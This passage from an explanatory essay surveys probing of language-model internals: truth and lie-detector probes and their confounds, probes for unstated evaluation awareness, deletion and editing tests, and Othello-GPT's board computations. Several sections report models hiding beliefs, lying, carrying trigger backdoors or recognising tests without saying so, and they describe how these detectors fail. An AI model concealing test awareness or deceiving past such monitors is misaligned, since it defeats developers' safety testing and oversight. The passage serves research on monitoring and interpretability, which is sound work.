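Levinstein and Herrmann also raised a problem that negated examples can't solve. A supervised probe must be trained on statements that people can label with confidence, and among such statements truth coincides with many other properties. The probe might detect "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" instead of truth alone. Researchers most want to use it on claims that nobody can label yet, where truth may not coincide with these other properties.

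In Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded answers are mostly right where the model should know the truth.
- Coherence: they fit together logically and survive rewording. A model that counts "Paris is in France" as true should count its negation as false.
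- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

Most truth probes are trained for accuracy alone, but contrast-consistent search, introduced in 2022, relies on coherence. It uses no labels and looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, with one of them close to 1. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, the probes met both requirements by detecting which sentence contained the negation. Such a probe calls every plain statement true and every negated one false, or the reverse, so its answers are consistent for each pair of sentences but don't depend on which sentence is true.

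The four conditions are a useful list of tests, but they serve two different purposes. Accuracy, coherence and use concern the role a belief plays in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because researchers can't do much with a representation that needs a new decoder for every subject. A model could therefore track truth in a different way for each subject and fail the uniformity condition.

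### Lie detectors that follow instructions

Researchers now train similar probes to detect lies in a model's own answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on data in which truth and a suspected confound would push the score in opposite directions. One confound was compliance with instructions. For example, a prompt might ask for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, so that the wrong answer "[11]" follows the instruction and the right answer "(13)" breaks it. On Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the eight probes scored below chance, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39, which means they tended to rate false answers that followed the instruction as more truthful than true answers that broke it.

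Another test used characters with false beliefs, such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. In the usual set-up, the character gives the false answers and the ordinary assistant gives the true ones, so a probe can succeed by recognising the character's instructions. To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues put the true and false answers after the same character's instructions. The AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 for a probe that reads the model's activations when the model is asked "Did you lie?"

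A score that low could mean that the probe tracks what the character believes. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, so they count a flat-earther's sincere claim that the Earth is flat as a lie. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would fail their test even though it measured something real.

They also trained a new probe on simple facts and on questions the model had been told to answer incorrectly. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the compliance test, which is expected because the training data was designed to break that correlation. Its 0.98 on the characters is more impressive, because the training data contained none of them.

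Results on simulated lies may still not hold for real ones. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, introduced the follow-up probe and evaluated it on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they held these beliefs. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

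### Does a model know that it is being tested?

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, but the results could mislead them if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The usual check is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models. A probe could in principle detect this unstated recognition.

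A probe meant to detect whether a model recognizes a test may instead detect format, because tests often look like exam questions and ordinary requests look like chat. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests, then rewrote some of the requests as benchmark-style questions. A probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Noël found a similar weakness in a dataset that contrasts artificial multiple-choice questions with real requests and was used for several published scores. A direction built to contain no information about evaluation reproduced much of each score.

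When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, the false alarms fell to 7.2%. But the probe may have learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. All the ordinary requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection of user chats, while the evaluation prompts came from other datasets. Devbunova also scored the probe on held-out examples from the same sources as the training examples.

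In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, but to keep any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then used the symbol as a known signal, checking whether probes fitted to the original model could predict it before it appeared.

Four of the ten probes used directions that contrast prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". Their median AUROCs across four datasets were between 0.45 and 0.56, while the best of the ten probes had a median of 0.66. One of the four contrast probes reached 0.93 on a reasoning benchmark but 0.44 to 0.49 on the other datasets. Every prompt in the reasoning benchmark began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with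 an AUROC of 0.97.

These results show that a developer couldn't rely on such probes as an alarm, but they don't show that the probes measure nothing. The symbol mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like a test question, not whether someone seemed to be checking the model's intentions, so a probe for signs of such checking would score badly here. Training may also have shifted the activations away from the directions found in the original model. The direction that scored 0.93 on one benchmark clearly had some connection with the symbol, since adding it to the activations raised the share of answers with the symbol from 5% to 41% on a set of harmful requests.

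### What transfer to new data can rule out

Testing a probe on a new kind of data is a common defence against these problems. This test can miss a probe that detects only the nuisance, because such a probe's accuracy on any dataset is the share of cases in which nuisance and target agree. If they agree in 90% of cases in both the old and the new data, the probe will be 90% accurate on both and will appear to generalise. If they agree in 50% of the new cases, accuracy drops to chance, and if they agree in 10%, it drops to 10%.

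Transfer to new data rules out only those correlated features whose link with the target weakens or reverses in that data. Azaria and Mitchell's probes transferred from one topic to another because none of the topics contained many negations. Earlier studies also reported that probes for evaluation awareness worked on new datasets, but Devbunova points out that the tests in those datasets usually still looked like tests.

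A failure to transfer is also easy to misread. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and events in fiction. Each probe worked on the other four kinds but did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) when a model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so there is a direction that covers them all, which the narrower probes missed. But a linear probe can add several narrow directions together, so this doesn't prove that the model has a single general representation of truth. A probe that succeeded on a kind of lying left out of its training data would be better evidence.

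A probe can pass tests for every suspected nuisance and still fail on another dataset. Von Klinski and colleagues designed three tests around particular nuisances, including compliance, and the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 was almost perfect in all three. But its AUROC was only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character's instructions. The researchers suspect that there are other, unidentified nuisances.

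## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

Even a probe that reads exactly the intended property may be reading something that has no effect on the model's output. Each layer applies its own weights to the activations it receives, and those weights can ignore the direction that the probe found. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) puts this formally. If do(M = m) means setting the property M to the value m by intervention, a model does not use M when

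P(output | do(M = m₁)) = P(output | do(M = m₂))

for all values m₁ and m₂. This can hold even if a probe decodes M successfully.

### Properties the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with up to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes scored almost the same on networks trained on an equal number of sentences with mixed tenses.

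Much of this came from the networks' initial word vectors, which an earlier model had learned from other text. When the team started from random vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 63%, which was still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

The same thing happened in an artificial task, where networks had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings and was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer activations, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

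These experiments don't quite show that the trained networks ignore the irrelevant property.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly, by deleting properties from BERT's activations and checking how well it still predicted words. They first trained a linear classifier to find a direction *w* that reveals the property. If *w* has length 1, then

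*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

removes everything that the activations *h* contain along that direction. They then trained another classifier on the remainder, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

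| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

(Word accuracy was about 94% before any removal.)

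Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT lowered its accuracy by 32 points, far more than deleting random directions did. Deleting information about phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, even though a probe could find those boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because deleting them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which destroys almost all the information BERT could use.

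Phrase boundaries may still matter elsewhere in the network. These figures are for the last layer, when the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, deleting the boundaries from the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and the middle layers mattered most. Information that a network used earlier can remain in a later layer that no longer uses it.

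Later layers can also rebuild information that a researcher deletes from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, without masking the input words, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. So when a deletion doesn't change the output, later layers may have restored the information.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

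Changing a property's value is a more precise test than deleting the property. After the opening E3, D3, C5, the disc on D4 is black and White has three legal moves: D6, F3 and F5. If D4 were white, White could also play B6, F2, F4 and F6. If Othello-GPT uses its encoding of D4, changing that encoding to white should make it predict all seven moves.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 2,000 positions. For each one, they chose a square and specified an edited board that differed from the real one only there. They then adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps,

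*x*′ = *x* − α ∂L/∂*x*,

where *x* is the activations, α is the step size and L measures how far their nonlinear probe's reading is from the edited board. The probe's own weights stayed fixed.

A single edit in the middle of the network didn't last. The next layer also draws on the activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the real board, and it tended to change the disc back. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every later layer. They then took the network's top predictions, as many as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal predictions and the missing legal moves.

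Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradual adjustment with one addition per layer, *x*′ = *x* + α*d*, where *d* is the linear probe's direction for a state such as "D4 is mine". They also tried changing squares to empty.

| Study | Edit | Average errors without edit | Average errors with edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Flip a disc, position reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Flip a disc, position unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
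| Nanda and colleagues | Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move among the top predictions takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the positions had none. The unreachable positions are especially informative, since the network can't have memorised the answers in training.

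Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* found that an edit in one layer could be enough in a similar network trained on 5 million games. In one example, flipping two discs after layer 4 gave nearly perfect predictions. Baldwin also replaced the whole board at once. This involved taking a board from a different game, calculating 512 activations that the linear probe would decode as that board, and overwriting the network's own activations with them. In the example shown, the network still clearly separated the new board's legal moves from illegal ones.

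Across about 28,000 such replacements, the best results came from layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. The most decodable layer isn't necessarily the best one to edit. (Baldwin plots the probability given to illegal moves and doesn't count errors, so these results aren't comparable with those in the table.)

### What a successful edit adds

The edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its encoding of the board, at least in positions like the ones tested. Changing an unused encoding would not affect the predictions, and an edit that merely disrupted the network would make them worse with no particular pattern. Neither explains why the edited network predicted the legal moves of a board it never received.

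Editing experiments reveal much less about how the network works out the board from past moves or predicts legal moves from the board. An edit writes in the board state directly, so it doesn't test whether the network applies the rule for flipping discs correctly. A network could also pass the test by predicting legal moves with either one general rule or a large collection of narrow ones.

The network may also be able to find legal moves without using its board representation. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most of the board is full by then and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues might be enough. Yet editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network may use both methods, perhaps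 making a rough prediction first and correcting it with the board.

Both Othello studies also checked only one prediction after each edit. For models that simulate a world step by step, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the edit to lead to the intended sequence of later states. That would come closer to testing whether a model has learned the rules by which its world changes.

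### When edits miss their target

An edit can change more than the researcher intended. When Baldwin flipped the disc on A1, the decoded disc on B2 also flipped, and the network wrongly gave the legal move B4 a low probability. Li and colleagues tried to prevent such side effects by penalising changes to other squares, but the penalty didn't clearly help. Errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with different penalties, compared with 0.22 without one. Their error count also misses any side effect that leaves the set of legal moves unchanged.

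We should expect side effects when we edit activations along a probe's direction, because the best direction for reading a property is often the wrong one for changing it. Suppose a network has two activations, *x*₁ = *z* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*, where *z* is the property of interest and *n* is unrelated. A linear probe can recover *z* perfectly by computing *x*₁ − *x*₂. But if we edit along the probe's direction, by adding 1 to *x*₁ and subtracting 1 from *x*₂, we raise *z* by 2 and also lower *n* by 1. To change *z* alone, we would have to change only *x*₁.

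An edit can also fail because the probe's training produced a poor direction, even when the network does use the property. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ordinary linear regression probes with ridge probes, which add a penalty on large weights. The ordinary probes decoded their targets but didn't work as directions for editing, even with exhaustive data for a small transformer. Ridge probes largely worked when the penalty strength was chosen by testing edits.

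Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. They edited BERT's encoding of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, as in "the boy with the keys locks the door", where BERT has to choose between "lock" and "locks". A second set of probes, which played no part in the edits, then read the edited activations. An edit is complete if these probes report the new value for the subject, and selective if their reading of the nearby noun, "keys", stays the same. For a replacement,

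C = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal) and S = 1 − δ(Q_after, Q_before)/*m*.

P and Q are the probe's probabilities for the subject and the other noun, δ is a distance from 0 to 1, and *m* is the largest possible change. The overall score is 2CS/(C + S), which is high only if both C and S are high. Canby and colleagues call this score "reliability", but it doesn't measure consistency across repeated measurements, and they define "selectivity" differently from Hewitt and Liang.

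| Edit in BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear replacement (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear replacement (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Linear removal (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Stronger edits tended to be more complete but eventually less selective. No method was best in every layer. Nonlinear replacement scored higher than linear replacement in layers 1 to 9 but lower in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer method achieved perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and had a higher overall score than older methods in almost every test.

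INLP's low completeness matters for amnesic probing, which relies on INLP. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but replaces the property instead of deleting it, so the classifiers can't explain the difference in completeness between the two methods. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is deletion. Changing "boy" to "boys" makes the subject plural, but no English noun lacks number, so deleting number creates activations that no sentence would produce. The probes that check the edit weren't trained on such activations, so their readings may mean little.

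All scores of this kind share this weakness because they use probes to judge edits made with probes. Canby and colleagues reduced the risk by training the checking probes on separate data in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated. Othello allows a better check because a game engine can list the legal moves for the edited board. Unnatural activations could easily cause wrong predictions, but it is hard to see how they would cause the right ones in more than nine positions out of ten. A successful edit is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a failed edit is that it doesn't.

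### Recent cases where decoding and use diverge

The most convincing evidence that a probe has found information the model does not use comes from studies in which one edit has no effect but another edit to the same network does. *When and How Long?* (2026) gave language models questions about the time between calendar dates. A probe recovered the day of the year from one layer almost perfectly, but removing the probe's direction had no effect on the answers. The study then used distributed alignment search, which tests edits to find directions that change the output as predicted. Removing the four dimensions it found in the same layer made performance collapse. The angle between the two sets of directions was no different from the angle expected by chance.

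A model may also use a different source of information from the one a probe finds. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to know which open bracket must be closed next. Probes could decode this bracket, the nesting depth and the distance to the match. Removing the corresponding directions had little effect, but preventing the network from attending to the correct open bracket sharply reduced accuracy over long distances. The network seems to look up the bracket when needed, which makes the decodable copy largely redundant.

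A low probe score also doesn't prove that a set of activations is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although probes could barely read the count.

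Sometimes a model uses information for one purpose but not for another. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, found that speaker identity and emotion remained decodable in every layer of language models that accept speech. Yet removing most of the variation specific to speech made the models slightly better at predicting text, because they had never learned to use it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) separated two uses of a single fact, such as an object's colour. In Falcon3, editing one set of directions always changed the colour the model reported, but changed a conclusion drawn from the colour only 49% of the time. Editing another set always changed the conclusion and changed the reported colour 29% of the time.

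### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

When a probe disagrees with a model's output, the output is sometimes wrong, so the disagreement is not always evidence against the probe. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that turn activations into simple statements. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the probes are meant to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They first identify the people and occupations in the activations for individual words, then match each person to an occupation using a "binding subspace", a set of directions along which the activations for "Greg" resemble those for "nurse" more than those for "physicist".

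Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple English templates, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The probes continued to describe the situation correctly in three settings where the models' answers did not: when the input contained instructions designed to mislead the model, when someone had trained the model to misbehave in response to a trigger, and when gender stereotypes distorted the answer. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often encode a faithful world model but report it unfaithfully. (They mean a representation of the situation in the text, without the rules by which it might change.)

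*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found a similar gap in ordinary mistakes. When language models gave a wrong answer, a probe could still identify the right one in 27% to 31% of cases. A similar probe trained on random labels reached only 10% to 15%, so the probe itself can't explain the whole result.

Such a gap doesn't show that the information is unused. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose that the right answer, Z, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that a network encodes Z perfectly. The network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. Answer 0 always has the higher score, so the network always chooses it and is wrong whenever Z is 1, even though a probe can read Z correctly every time. But Z still affects the output, because changing it from 0 to 1 raises the probability of answer 1 from 12% to 27%. A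 test that checked only which answer the network chose would miss this effect.

Propositional probes can therefore be valid measures of what a model encodes even when its answers contradict them. That may be enough for a monitoring system meant to catch unfaithful answers. But correct propositions don't show that the model uses them when it answers faithfully. They might only record what the text states, such as that Greg is a nurse, without affecting the answer. To test this, a researcher could edit the encoded occupation in an ordinary prompt and check whether the answer changes, then repeat the edit in a prompt where the model answers unfaithfully. If only the first edit changed the answer, the misleading input would have stopped the model from using information that it normally uses.

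## Is a state computed by many local rules still a world model?

The editing experiments do not show how Othello-GPT computes the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. It might follow a compact procedure, such as replaying the game and flipping the trapped discs, or it might combine many narrow rules, each about a few squares, whose mistakes mostly cancel out. A linear probe could read the board with 99% accuracy in either case.

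In a 2024 interim report, researchers traced parts of this computation neuron by neuron. Their best guess was that the network has only the narrow rules, but they could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside them.

### A rule about one line of squares

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier moves to the current one, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each move's activations separately. Othello-GPT has 2,048 MLP neurons per layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations and, when the sum is high enough, "fires" by adding a fixed list of numbers to those activations. Comparing a neuron's weights with the linear probe's directions shows which squares it responds to and which it changes.

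Tracking which squares are empty is fairly easy compared with working out who owns a disc, because the network only has to record which moves have occurred. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note from the same project, attention in the first layer passes this information on to later moves.

The best-documented rule for ownership concerns A4, on the edge of the board, and the next three squares towards the centre, B4, C4 and D4. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the rule marks all three as "yours". (D4 is a centre square, so it is never empty.) The labels are from the point of view of the player who moves next, so discs that the opponent has just captured are "yours".

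A companion case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, examined this rule in 50 games. One neuron in layer 1, the second of eight layers, carries it out. The neuron fired in the 44 games where B4 and C4 were both occupied when someone played A4, and stayed inactive in the other six. The network checks B4 using three attention heads, which copy a signal from the move where someone played B4. If that signal is missing, another neuron fires and blocks the first neuron.

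The rule doesn't check who owned the discs on B4 and C4, or whether the line ends in a disc of the right colour, so it goes wrong when A4 is legal because of some other line. It was right about both squares in 37 of the 44 games (84%). In the other seven, at least one of the two discs was "mine".

Later layers corrected all seven mistakes. In one game, the probe classified both discs as "yours" after layer 2, was ambiguous after layer 3, and correctly classified them as "mine" after layer 4. The case study doesn't trace the neurons that made the corrections. Some of the apparent ambiguity may come from the probe, since the team trained it on layer 6 and used it on every layer.

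In the one example that the case study measured, the rule was right but accounted for only 20% to 25% of the shift towards the correct owner of C4. Many such rules would have to combine to produce the board.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

To find out how the network gets from the board to its predictions, the team looked for neurons that detect legal moves. They counted 1,036 board patterns that can make a move legal, one for each combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. (Of these, 76 belong to the four centre squares, where nobody can play, which leaves 960 that can occur.)

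They found 610 neurons that detect the patterns for one particular move with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. F1 is high only if a neuron fires in nearly all positions that contain one of its patterns and in hardly any others. By this standard, the neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns, and with a threshold of 0.9 they covered 90.6%.

The team then switched off these neurons one at a time. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. In layer 7 it raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there suppress legal moves. The team suspects they help even out the probabilities, since the players in the training games chose among legal moves at random.

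Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, regardless of which moves were played. The move number is a useful clue because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

The interim report describes the whole computation as a set of heuristics, but some of these are exact rules. A neuron that detects a complete pattern performs an exact check on a small part of the board, because a complete pattern always makes a move legal. The A4 rule and the move-number neurons are heuristics in the stricter sense, because they are often right but not always.

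Two members of the team later helped to automate the search. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may follow rules that need more than four questions, or no simple rule at all.

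To test the trees, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each playable square, either of which makes a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons for the first pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the second. Outside the middle 16 squares, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of positions with the first pattern and 8% of positions with the second. The neurons therefore help detect their own patterns. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of positions with the first pattern, so other parts of the network must support it too.

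### Would an exact algorithm look any different?

Readers of the interim report questioned whether finding many local rules is evidence against an algorithm. A circuit that adds two binary numbers in parallel consists of simple logical operations on individual digits, none of which looks like addition. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over every square and direction. If a computer ran all those checks at once, an observer would see no loop, only hundreds of tests that looked unrelated.

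One way to tell the difference comes from circuit theory, where a family of circuits is "uniform" if one program can generate the circuit for every input size. By analogy, a set of local rules amounts to a compact algorithm if a short description generates them all. The patterns for legal moves meet this condition because a single sentence describes them all. The A4 rule fits less well, because the team found that it doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. The rule's mistakes are weaker evidence against a compact algorithm, since parallel circuits can also produce wrong intermediate results that later steps suppress.

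The structure of a transformer also rules out the most obvious algorithm, which is to replay the game move by move, finishing each board before starting the next. Each layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is ready in layer 5, the network can first use it in layer 6 at move 21. It could not use the following board until layer 7, after which no layers are left. A game can last 60 moves, so Othello-GPT has to work from partly computed boards, and approximate rules may be close to the best method it has.

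*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), a post based on a bachelor's thesis, found signs that the network reuses partly computed boards. Most attention heads read mainly from one player's moves. They seem to copy the owner of each disc from earlier boards, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves at which the disc flipped. This works like a weighted average, so older boards can help correct a recent mistake. A simplified version of the mechanism agreed with the real attention layers on 82% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square.

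The post also reports a failed test of narrow rules for flipping discs. Each rule specified a disc at the end of a line, a direction and the number of discs to flip. The author identified the neurons that were more active when each rule applied. For each move, the author kept only the neurons for the relevant rules and set the others to their average activation. If those neurons computed the flips, the right discs should still have flipped. But the results were no better than with every neuron set to its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that the experiment left most neurons unchanged.

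The author calls this mild evidence against the narrow-rules account, but warns that the test covered only one set of rules and that the code might contain a bug. The tested rules were also more exact than the one for A4, which ignores the disc at the end of the line. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against exact flipping rules than against a collection of rough ones.

### Different algorithms for the same state

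Probing every layer can sometimes reveal which algorithm a network uses. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on a puzzle in which each move rearranges three or five objects and the model must give their order after every move. They worked out in advance what probes should find if a model used each of four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Method | Probe for the order | Probe for parity |
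| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | Apply one move per layer | Improves linearly with depth | Improves linearly or stays flat |
| Parallel | Combine all moves in a fixed number of layers | Perfect from a fixed layer | Perfect from a fixed layer |
| Associative | Combine neighbouring groups of moves | Improves exponentially | Improves exponentially or stays flat |
| Parity-associative | Find the parity, then work out the rest associatively | Improves exponentially | Perfect from an early layer |

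Parity is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce an order. It is easy to compute, because the parity of the final order is just the sum of the parities of the moves:

ε(*s*ₜ) = Σ ε(*a*ᵢ) mod 2,

where *s*ₜ is the order after move *t*, *a*ᵢ is the *i*th move, and ε is 0 for even and 1 for odd. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders.

The associative method works because any two moves in a row have the same effect as a single rearrangement. A network can therefore combine moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. After *l* layers, it has computed the combined effect of the last 2ˡ moves, so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100.

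The trained models consistently showed signs of one of the two associative methods, and sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which one. Experiments that replaced activations with those from another sequence gave results consistent with the probes. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that each pattern is necessary for its algorithm but doesn't prove that the model uses that algorithm.

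Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences of lengths seen in training, but the purely associative models were generally more accurate on longer ones. In the parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct at lengths where the full order was no longer correct. Probing earlier layers for parity would distinguish the two kinds of model, even when both have high probe scores in the last layer.

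Poor probe scores in early layers also don't rule out an exact computation. In the associative method, those layers contain the combined effects of short runs of moves rather than the current order, so a probe for the order fails there. Othello-GPT probably can't use this method efficiently, however, because the effect of an Othello move depends on the board. Describing the joint effect of several moves therefore takes far more information than describing the effect of one.

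### States assembled only when needed

Larger language models may not keep a running record of the state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that describe the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The main results are for CodeLlama-13B.

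If the model updated its representation of every box as it processed the text, its activations at the last word might reveal where every object was. Tang and colleagues trained "global" probes to say which box, if any, contained a given object, and "local" probes to say whether the object was in the box that the question asked about. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% by chance. The local probes were almost 90% accurate, compared with about 50% by chance. The global probes therefore covered at most about a fifth of the range between chance and perfect accuracy, while the local probes covered about four-fifths.

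The model seems to gather the relevant statements in parallel once it reaches the question. If it instead worked through the changes to the relevant box one layer at a time, probes for the box's earlier contents should do best in earlier layers, but they didn't.

This method has a weakness when an object leaves a box. The model tags the object, which suppresses it as an answer in general, instead of cancelling its link with that box. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of mistakes, confirmed that models made them, and partly corrected them by neutralising the tag.

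Linear probes could miss a state that the model encodes nonlinearly or spreads over many words. Tang and colleagues reduced this worry by probing other positions, including the descriptions of the changes, and finding no updated contents there either. They suspect the model has little reason to track each change because the text names every object.

It may also matter when a task requires the state. Othello-GPT has to predict a legal move after every move, so it needs the board throughout the game. A language model needs the contents of a box only when the next word depends on them. A probe at the final word can therefore find an accurate local state even if the model never had a state of the whole world to update.

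### Do networks encode the rules?

A board probe measures the state, so evidence about the rules has to come from experiments that vary or break them. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks like Othello-GPT on games with different rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. The same list of moves can be legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards.

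A network trained on equal numbers of standard Othello and NoMidFlip games encoded the board in much the same way for both. In NoMidFlip games, edits made with a probe trained on standard Othello worked almost as well as edits made with NoMidFlip's own probe. From layer 5 onwards, another probe identified which game was being played with about 90% accuracy.

Chawla and colleagues traced this information to a small group of components in layers 4 and 5. The MLP in layer 4 responds to squares where the two games imply different owners. To test whether the network uses this circuit, they took sequences that were legal in both games and measured the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in only one. Moves legal only in standard Othello received 48% of that probability. Pushing the circuit one way raised the share to 68%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1%. The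 same intervention on a neighbouring attention head had no effect.

This is better evidence about rules than a board probe can provide, because the moves stay the same and only the rules differ. But the edits select which rules the network applies without showing how it encodes them, because two collections of narrow rules with a switch between them would give the same result.

Cao and colleagues took sequences of legal Othello moves and made the last move illegal by replacing it with a move to an occupied square, a move that trapped no discs, or a move that only the opponent could have made. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's layer 5 activations distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A second probe identified the type of violation, or its absence, with 78% accuracy, where chance was 25%.

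The probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64, although these are the easiest illegal moves to detect from the input. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the centre squares, which start occupied, so every move to an occupied square repeats an earlier move and could be caught by searching for repeats. The training data also contained no illegal moves, so the probe may be detecting unusual activations rather than the result of a rule check.

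Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next,

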